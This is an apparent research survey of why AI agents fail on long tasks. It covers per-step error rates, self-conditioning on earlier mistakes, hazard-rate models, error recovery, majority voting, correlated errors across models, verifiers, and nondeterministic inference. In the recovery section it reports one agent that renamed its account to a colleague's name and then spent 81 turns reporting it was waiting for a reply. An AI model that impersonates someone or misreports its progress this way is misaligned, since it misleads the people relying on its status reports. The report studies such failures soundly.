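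Even with an entirely correct history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Length causes that part of the decline, and larger models largely overcame it. Accuracy also fell as the history contained more errors, and increasing model size did not help with this. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history but got steadily worse as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Developers first train language models to predict the next token, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a plausible continuation.

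Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha's group suggests two possible causes. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right rather than continuing the text plausibly. The second is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn afresh. Deleting old turns from the prompt also helped models that didn't reason, but this is possible only when the model won't need anything in those turns later.

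Asking models to check their previous answers worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner and then did worse. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the final total right at least 80% of the time. The last column below gives the implied error rate per step, assuming errors are equally likely at every step and never corrected.

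| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, without reasoning | 6 at most | 1 in 27 or worse |

These models, all released by August 2025, differ by a factor of more than 300. All of them, including GPT-5, are autoregressive, so LeCun's e isn't the same for every language model.

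Testing single steps would hide most of these differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's implied accuracy is 99.8% per step and GPT-5's is 99.99%, a small difference that lets GPT-5 complete a task 18 times as long. Doubling the length of task a model can complete requires halving its error rate, so length can keep doubling at a steady rate while the gains in accuracy shrink. Models can therefore improve rapidly on long tasks even when their progress on short questions seems to have stalled.

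Adding numbers is very different from most agents' work, and an agent with a calculator would not do it this way. To check for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues went through failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on an online shopping benchmark and 48% on a simulated household benchmark looked like self-conditioning. These estimates are rough, because it is often hard to tell which step of a realistic task was wrong. The experiment with rewritten histories is much better evidence that self-conditioning exists, and its absence in reasoning models is good evidence that it isn't permanent.

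### Do agents have a half-life?

In most real work there is no natural unit of a step. Writing a program might be one step or a thousand, depending on how finely someone divides it. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord avoided the problem by using the time a task takes a skilled person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant, so that every minute of human working time carries the same risk of failure. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If h is its 50% horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability

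0.5^(t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days.

Ord compared this with METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

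In METR's data, people did better on long tasks than they would have if their risk of failure had stayed constant over time. They succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant risk would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed METR's data with a formula that allows the hazard to change. He was thinking of cancer in whales, which have a thousand times as many cells as people but nothing like a thousand times as much cancer, probably because they are better at correcting errors. The formula, a Weibull curve, adds a shape parameter k:

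0.5^((t/h)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's constant hazard. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and for people. It was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but k had no clear relation to model size.

Ord changed his mind within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He described the values of k as clustered around 0.6.

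The choice of curve matters a lot to anyone who needs high reliability. Kinniment and colleagues reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the task length it completes at success rate s is 27 hours × (ln s / ln 0.5)^(1/k). The table shows the results for several values of k and for the logistic curve METR uses, with an 80% horizon one fifth of the 50% horizon.

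| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 108-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes | 9% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (the human value) | 1.3 hours | 1 second | 31% |
| Logistic | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes | 23% |

An agent whose hazard falls during a task succeeds more often on very long tasks, and less often on short ones, than an agent with a constant hazard and the same 50% horizon. With k at 0.6, it succeeds on one in five tasks four times as long as that horizon, compared with one in 16 under a constant hazard. But its success rate drops below 99% on tasks that take a human more than 84 seconds, compared with 23 minutes under a constant hazard.

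The value of k also affects how long high reliability will take to reach. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the shape of the curve stays the same, agents would reach 99% success on today's 27-hour tasks in about 22 months under a constant hazard, and in about three years if k is 0.6. Either would be a delay rather than a lasting limit, provided the trend continues.

Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), a slightly longer version of Ord's paper, includes a result that holds for any choice of curve. The horizon at every success rate grows by the same factor if, and only if, the hazard falls by that factor at every point in a task. METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate. Taken at face value, this means agents have improved by failing less often throughout a task, with the hazard halving each time the horizon doubled.

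### How uncertain is the shape?

The data barely distinguish between these curves. Hamilton's Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve, and he calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain." Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart for very easy tasks would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, whereas METR's January 2026 suite had 228.

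METR's 80% horizons are less useful than they seem. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that its logistic curve has only two parameters, so it can't separately fit the tasks a model usually completes and the tasks it usually fails. As a result, a model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

The human row in the table is also suspect. A person who can do 27 hours of skilled work half the time surely has a 99% horizon longer than one second. The low value of k more likely reflects differences between people and between tasks. Some of METR's contractors may have lacked the knowledge for a particular task and failed early, while the rest were likely to succeed from the start.

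*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same problem affects the estimates for AI. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that an agent has a constant 1% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a constant 10% chance in each hour of a hard one. It fails 5.5% of one-hour tasks. Its success rate is about 47% on 20-hour tasks and 46% on 21-hour tasks, so the hourly risk of failure appears to have fallen to about 2%. The risk never changed within any task, but most of the agent's successes on long tasks are on easy ones.

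METR's tasks do vary like this. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. Zhao proves that when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in most of METR's results, the logistic curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote in 2025. So a k of 0.6 describes how success falls across a set of tasks and doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

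Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two effects, because the task's difficulty stays the same. If an agent that succeeds once on a task nearly always succeeds again, differences between tasks account for much of the failure. Zhao applied this method to METR's data. For leading models, the typical k was about 1.9 on the newer task suite and 2.6 on the older one, which would mean that the hazard rises during a task. But when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models in the newer data had a k clearly above 1. Published estimates of k for leading models range from 0.6 to 2.6, so some imply that the hazard falls during a task and others that it rises.

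Zhao's method also requires the first hour of a ten-hour task to be as hard as a one-hour task. But in a controlled experiment, models did worse on the same opening steps when the task was longer. Zhao gave the small model Qwen3-8B chains of 24 or 48 arithmetic steps, in which the first 24 steps were identical. The model got those steps right in 87.1% of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 71.6% of 800 when another 24 followed. With the open model gpt-oss-20b and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the difference was 31.5 percentage points.

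Many of the extra errors came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen3-8B the longer lists added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to that of a short task. Both models are small and the task is artificial, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a leading agent. Still, the result agrees with Sinha's that a longer task can make each step harder, so success falls faster than p^n. Dividing the work removed the extra errors, which suggests a remedy, but somebody has to know the correct intermediate value.

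### What recovery changes

The assumption that matters most for very long tasks is that errors are permanent. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a model in which an agent is either on course or off course and can return. Suppose the agent goes off course at 1% of steps, and each later step has a 20% chance of bringing it back. After many steps, the chance that it is on course settles at

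0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01),

or about 95%, however long the task is. Without recovery, its chance of still being on course after 1,000 steps is 0.004%.

Some errors can't be fixed. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps and fixes all but one in ten, the rate of fatal errors falls to 0.1% per step, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Making a tenth as many errors and fixing none would have the same effect, so a developer can work on whichever is easier.

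Agents still miss many chances to recover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner," sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang's group examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The original error typically came 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure was visible. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

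These percentages do not give a recovery rate, because the researchers excluded runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and went on to succeed. A Claude model did the annotation, and its choice of the original error is partly a matter of judgment. But the study shows that the agents could have avoided many of these failures with information they already had.

One remedy is to let the agent return to an earlier point in the task with information from its failed attempt. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a program that does this by saving both the agent's context and the state of its environment. It raised success rates on long engineering tasks with several models. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would probably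 have followed again.

Recovery also depends on whether the agent can do the task. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* gave GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated chances to repair programs that had failed their tests. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed. More than half of the total improvement came on the first retry. In 38% to 49% of the cases that never recovered, the model submitted the same wrong program ten times. Assuming a fixed 20% chance of recovery at each step is therefore too optimistic for hard tasks, where an agent that has missed the error twice will probably keep missing it. Showing the models their full history of attempts didn't help, and on the hardest set of problems it lowered success by 7.5 percentage points.

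Agents seem to be worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognizing external ones. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites benchmark evidence of this and proposes training agents on the points where successful and unsuccessful runs diverge. Agents have already improved somewhat without that method. In METR's tests, for example, o1 repeated failed actions much less often than GPT-4.

### The part that is inevitable

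If the chance of an unrepaired error never falls below some fixed e per step, an agent's probability of completing n steps can't exceed (1 − e)^n. The task length at which it succeeds half the time can't exceed about 0.69/e steps, however capable it is otherwise. If the risk per step falls as the task goes on, success declines more slowly but may still approach zero, as it does under a Weibull model with k = 0.6. Success stays above some positive level at every length only if the cumulative risk of unrepaired error stays below a finite limit, however long the task gets.

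But nobody needs an agent to complete infinitely long tasks, so the size of e matters more than whether it is zero. To complete a million steps with 99% success, an agent can make only about one unrepaired error per 100 million steps. That is roughly 10,000 times lower than the error rate implied by GPT-5's additions, which the model did without an outside tool to check its work. The arithmetic doesn't rule out reaching the required rate through a combination of better models and better repair, but there is no guarantee that they will get there.

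LeCun was right that training alone may never bring e to zero, but this doesn't show that language models are doomed on long tasks. They would be doomed only if e stopped falling at a level too high for useful work and the remaining errors went uncorrected. The errors most likely to go uncorrected are actions that no one can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and wrong assumptions that nothing later in the task contradicts.

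## Can reliable systems be built from unreliable agents?

A system can catch mistakes that the agents in it miss. The simplest way is to give the same step to several agents and take the majority answer. If the agents err independently, a few votes can make errors extremely rare. In 2025, researchers used voting to get a small model through more than a million steps without an error. But different runs and different models make some of the same mistakes, and voting can't remove those. A verifier sometimes can, if the work is of a kind that can be checked.

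### Von Neumann's threshold

Early computers used vacuum tubes and relays that sometimes failed. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from such parts in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956.

His basic device takes three lines that should all carry the same signal and passes on whatever at least two of them carry. Suppose each line is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the device itself malfunctions with probability ε. Its output is then wrong with probability

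ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three lines are wrong. If each line has a 1% chance of being wrong (η) and the voting device has a 0.1% chance of failing (ε), voting reduces the error from 1% to 0.13%, most of which comes from the voting device. Adding more voting devices in series keeps the error near 0.1%. But if ε is one sixth or more, each round of voting adds more error than it removes, and the chance of a wrong output approaches 50%. For a construction that works with any circuit, von Neumann needed ε to be below 0.73%.

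To get below the error rate of the last device in the chain, he replaced every line with a bundle of lines and treated the signal as "yes" if at least 93% of them were active. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 tubes, each failing once in 200 operations, would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. That was impractical in 1952, but adding 25% more lines would have made the machine about 1,600 times more reliable.

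Agents have one advantage over vacuum tubes, which is that an ordinary program can count their votes and almost never miscounts, so ε is close to zero. If each agent is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. Taking three votes at every step would raise the chance of completing a 1,000-step task from about one in 23,000 to 74%, and taking five would raise it to 99%.

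Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose an agent is right 30% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. A majority vote over five attempts is right only 16% of the time, and adding more votes lowers that further. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this effect in small models on most problems in a hard science test.

### A million steps without an error

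*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the whole solution could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but failed almost completely with more.

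Meyerson's group divided the task as finely as possible. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering, made a single move. Each prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a procedure known to work. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the new position, which went into the next prompt. No prompt included any earlier moves, so a long history couldn't confuse the model.

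For each step, the program collected at least three answers and accepted one when it had three more votes than any other. It threw away answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both were signs that the model had become confused. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, a rule that requires a lead of k votes picks the wrong answer with probability

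1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k).

The model's shorter answers had an error rate of roughly one in 1,000. At that rate, with a required lead of three votes, the chance of choosing a wrong answer is about one in a billion per step, and the chance of any error in the whole run is about 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. At this error rate, raising the lead by one vote allows a task about a thousand times as long.

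The system made every move correctly, but it needed more than three million calls and about a billion tokens for a puzzle that a few lines of ordinary code can solve. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, since they wanted to test long execution rather than solve the puzzle. They also found that GPT-4.1-mini with voting was a better value than the most accurate model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which made fewer errors per step but cost thousands of dollars more.

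The errors were nearly independent. When the model attempted the same 10,000 steps twice, it never failed on the same step both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one step needed 18 votes. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, but in the wrong answers on that step, the model mistook the first disk listed on one peg, disk 14, for the top disk, which was disk 2. The vote would have been closer if the model had not written the resulting position in two different ways, which split the wrong votes.

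The experiment shows that small per-step errors need not ruin a very long task, but the puzzle is unusually well suited to voting. Someone already knew a correct procedure, each step was easy, everything the model needed fitted into a short prompt, and a program could tell whether two answers matched. Some office work has these features, such as copying records from one system to another under fixed rules. Designing a new program or investigating why sales have fallen lacks them, because nobody knows the steps in advance, the reasons for one decision matter to later ones, and two good answers may be worded very differently. If another model has to judge whether those answers agree, counting the votes also becomes unreliable.

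Voting also takes many more calls when the steps are larger. If each call had to make 1,000 moves with a 1% error rate per move, a fully correct answer would appear only about once in 23,000 calls. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson's group had models decide how to divide multiplication problems into steps, with votes on both the division and the answers. The system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The result is encouraging, but people worked out how to divide multiplication into steps long ago, and they haven't done that for most projects.

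### When the voters share their errors

Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, and every copy of the agent makes a tenth of those errors, perhaps because they all get the same tax rule wrong. Then all the copies vote for the same wrong answer on 0.1% of steps, and adding more votes can reduce only the other 0.9%.

| Votes | Error if all errors are independent | Error if a tenth are shared |
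|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.030% | 0.124% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

At 0.1% per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is 37% however many copies vote.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general rule for two models that check the same claims. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

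p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each have a 1% error rate, both will fail on the same task 0.01% of the time if their errors are uncorrelated, and 0.11% of the time if the correlation is 0.1. So when errors are rare, even a weak correlation accounts for nearly all the errors that get past both models.

Measured correlations are usually well above 0.1. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), converts the number of models k and their average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes. For these nine models it gives 2.2, and at this correlation, adding more models could never raise it above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had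 been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected, and unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time instead of 90.9%.

Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but they disagreed considerably on many items. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings of an unclear sentence. But the nine models' votes were also equivalent to only about two independent votes when choosing the better of two chatbot answers, so unclear sentences can't be the whole explanation.

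Using more models doesn't solve the problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test. Neither a vote among the models nor a program that picks one model's answer can therefore score above 94.8% on that test. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so a few mistakes in the answer key would change it noticeably. All the models also failed on 7.9% of the programming problems, which a computer graded by running the code.

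A single model also repeats errors across runs. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, five times each. GPT-5's first answers were correct 97.3% of the time. If its errors had been independent, a majority vote over five runs would have been right about 99.98% of the time, but it was right 99.0% of the time. On the questions the vote still got wrong, the model typically gave the same answer in all five runs.

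The table below compares votes with single models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), repeated runs of a Gemini model misread the video in the same ways, such as counting one person twice because they appeared in two shots.

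| Task and voters | Majority vote | Single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, nine models | 72.0% | 71.8% (best of the nine) |
| Colombian law, 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% (best of the 15) |
| Video questions, three runs of one model | 77.4% | 78.5% (one ordinary run) |
| Law school admission test, five runs of GPT-5 | 99.0% | 97.3% (first run) |

Comparing the vote with the best single model, chosen after seeing the results, puts the vote at a slight disadvantage because a user may not know in advance which model is best. But a user who does know would often do better to rely on that model alone.

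Choosing models that differ from one another makes their majority votes somewhat more reliable. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that groups selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority votes than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, with reductions of 0.2 to 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions. Mixing models from different developers may not be enough. Gorbett's group, which read models' verdicts from their internal activity, found a correlation of 0.26 between models from different families, compared with 0.36 within a family. Pairing models across families cut the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

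### Do stronger models share more of their errors?

Different language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. The more accurate the two models were, the larger the share of their joint errors that matched, even when different companies had made them.

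Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42 when they judged pairs of chatbot answers, about the same as two Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a weaker open one was only 0.07.

Stronger models can still make a better panel even though their errors are more correlated. By the formula above, two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1, are both wrong on 1.9% of questions. For two models that are each wrong 2% of the time, with a correlation of 0.42, the figure is 0.9%. The stronger pair has the lower error rate, but adding a second model helps it less, cutting errors by a little more than twofold, compared with about fivefold for the weaker pair.

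*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) supports the same conclusion by comparing two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping each model's weights the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one mathematics test, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. But the share of problems on which a model was wrong more often than right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly canceled out, and on that mathematics test voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with reasoning on or off.

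None of these studies establishes why good models tend to miss the same questions. The models learn from much of the same text, so they may pick up the same misconceptions. The easy errors may also disappear first as models improve, leaving questions that have a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Better training could correct a misconception, but a mistake in the answer key is a fault in the test.

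### What disagreement reveals

Repeated runs are useful even without voting, because disagreement between them is a sign that an answer may be wrong. GPT-5's first answers to Ku's 1,037 questions included about 28 errors. The five runs disagreed on about 75 questions, and those included the 18 errors that voting corrected. Someone who reviewed those 75 questions would have found most of the errors while reading 7% of the test.

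Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard for agents that use tools, described in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*. Their program has the agent write the same tool request several times, measures how much the versions differ, and replaces the request with "I don't know" if they differ too much. A correct request scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. On a set of 10,000 requests, the filter raised the average score of an agent built on a small Llama model from 0.34 to 0.45. When the filter could also use signals from inside the model, the average reached 0.54.

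The filter helped much less when the agent should have requested no tool. Comparing the text of the requests raised the score only from 0.025 to 0.042 in those cases, perhaps because the agent kept making the same unnecessary request. Comparing runs can't reveal an error that appears in all of them. Althoubi describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues compared fifteen answers to each question and tested how well disagreement separated wrong answers from right ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, disagreement scored 0.88 for errors that varied between runs and 0.46 for errors that were the same every time.

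Asking the question differently exposes some of these errors. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If a model accepts both, we can tell it has made a mistake without an answer key. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so this test misses the error. Of the claims that two models both accepted, 37% were false in the worst case, but contradictions proved only 11% false.

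### Checking instead of voting

A verifier can find an error that every agent makes, provided it doesn't make the same error. Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It contains no language model, so it doesn't make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the proof. An agent may fail a thousand times and still deliver a correct proof on the next attempt. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because the checker can't.

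Test suites are weaker, since they cover only some of the inputs a program may receive. Tests can also be wrong, like the desktop test that checked the inactivity timeout when the user had asked about screen dimming.

How good a verifier must be depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability a and keeps trying until the verifier accepts a result. If the verifier accepts every correct result and a fraction f of wrong ones, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

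(1 − a)f / (a + (1 − a)f).

With f at 1%, an agent that is right 90% of the time has a final error rate of 0.1%. If it is right only 30% of the time, so that voting would make matters worse, the error rate is still only 2.3%. But if it is right 1% of the time, half of the accepted results are wrong. Hard tasks therefore need stricter verifiers, because the agent makes so many wrong attempts that some get through. The formula also assumes that the agent doesn't keep repeating a mistake the verifier misses.

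Verifiers can pick out good answers that voting discards. On 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, while the vote scored 84.3%. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, but a perfect verifier could have used them all. Ku trained a small model to grade reasoning on the admission test and had it choose among five answers from another copy of the same model. The grader raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.6%, compared with 55.8% for voting. The test had only 77 questions, so the grader beat voting by six questions. In several cases, though, it chose a correct answer that only one or two of the five runs had given.

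Much valuable work has no fast verifier. A company that enters a new market may need years to find out whether the advice was good, and carefully reviewing a long legal opinion can take nearly as long as writing one. The usual substitute is another language model, which brings back correlated errors. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the judge's own company, because a judge marks an error as correct when it would have made the same one. Gorbett's group trained a detector to find errors that two models share. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of claims but at most 0.66 on new kinds.

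### The price of a further reduction

If agents make independent errors and each is wrong 1% of the time, every two votes added to a majority vote cut its error rate about thirtyfold. The agents can vote at the same time, so the work takes no longer. This is the favorable case from the start of this report, in which each tenfold cut in errors takes about as much extra work as the one before. These gains stop abruptly when agents share errors.

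Suppose one attempt at a task costs $1, the agent is wrong 1% of the time, and a tenth of its errors are shared. An expert charges $50 to review the result and catches 90% of the errors left after five votes. The last column shows how much an undetected error must cost for each purchase to pay for itself.

| Purchase | Added cost | Remaining error | Worth buying if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
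| Three votes instead of one | $2 | 0.124% | about $230 |
| Five votes instead of three | $2 | 0.101% | about $8,500 |
| Seven votes instead of five | $2 | 0.100% | about $290,000 |
| An expert review after five votes | $50 | 0.010% | about $55,000 |

A company that loses $1,000 per error should pay for three votes and accept the remaining 0.124% error rate. This is a practical limit that would change if attempts became cheaper or errors more expensive. A company that loses $100,000 per error should pay another $2 for two more votes, then pay for the expert review as well. If the expert has the same false belief as the agents, the review won't catch the error, and the shared 0.1% error rate will remain until someone finds a different kind of check or trains a better model.

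## Is randomness in agents' behavior permanent?

The same agent can respond differently to the same request for four reasons:

- A sampling program picks each word partly at random.
- The hardware rounds numbers differently depending on how busy it is.
- The prompt differs slightly, for example in its date or wording.
- The environment has changed since the last run.

Random word choice and rounding differences are engineering choices, and developers can now remove both for a modest loss of speed. Newer OpenAI models are less sensitive to small changes in the prompt, at least on a question with a calculable answer. A changing environment will make runs differ however good the agent is. But removing randomness doesn't make an agent reliable, because it may make the same mistake every time.

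### How a model picks its words

A language model computes a score for every possible next token. A sampling program then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. If token i has the score zᵢ and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is

e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the program picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. That chance approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero, so "temperature zero" means always picking the token with the highest score.

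Users can't always choose the temperature. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any value they send, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Anthropic chose this restriction, and nothing in the technology requires it.

### Why temperature zero still varies

Computers store the numbers in these calculations with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme case in which the same eight numbers have 102 different totals, depending on the order.

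Many engineers blamed the graphics processor (GPU) for changing the order. Its cores work at the same time, so perhaps whichever finished first had its result added first. Thinking Machines Lab argued that this is the wrong explanation for language models. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time. The order depends instead on how many requests the server is handling:

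1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together.
2. Small programs called kernels do the arithmetic. With a large batch, a kernel can give each core a whole sum to work out. With a small batch, many cores would be idle, so the kernel cuts each sum into pieces and adds the pieces up at the end.
3. Cutting up the sum changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.
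4. The tokens' scores shift by a tiny amount. If two tokens were almost tied for first place, the winner may change.
5. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so from there on the two texts can drift apart.

A user can't tell how busy the server is, so the variation looks random. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City."

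### Adding in a fixed order

The remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which adds up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab divided the work the same way for every batch, which made this operation about 20% slower than the standard library. Attention was harder, because a kernel has to split the sums over a long prompt to be fast enough. Standard kernels vary the number of pieces with the load, so they might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 at one moment and two of 500 at another. The new kernel fixes the size of the pieces, so it always splits 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

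With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 55 seconds instead of 26. A better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds.

Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced the same approach for SGLang, a widely used program for running models on servers. But the approach still slowed ordinary service. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with 11 simultaneous requests, where making just one reproducible forced the whole batch through the slower kernels and cut output by 56%. The paper suggests that this is why companies mostly used the method for debugging and verification.

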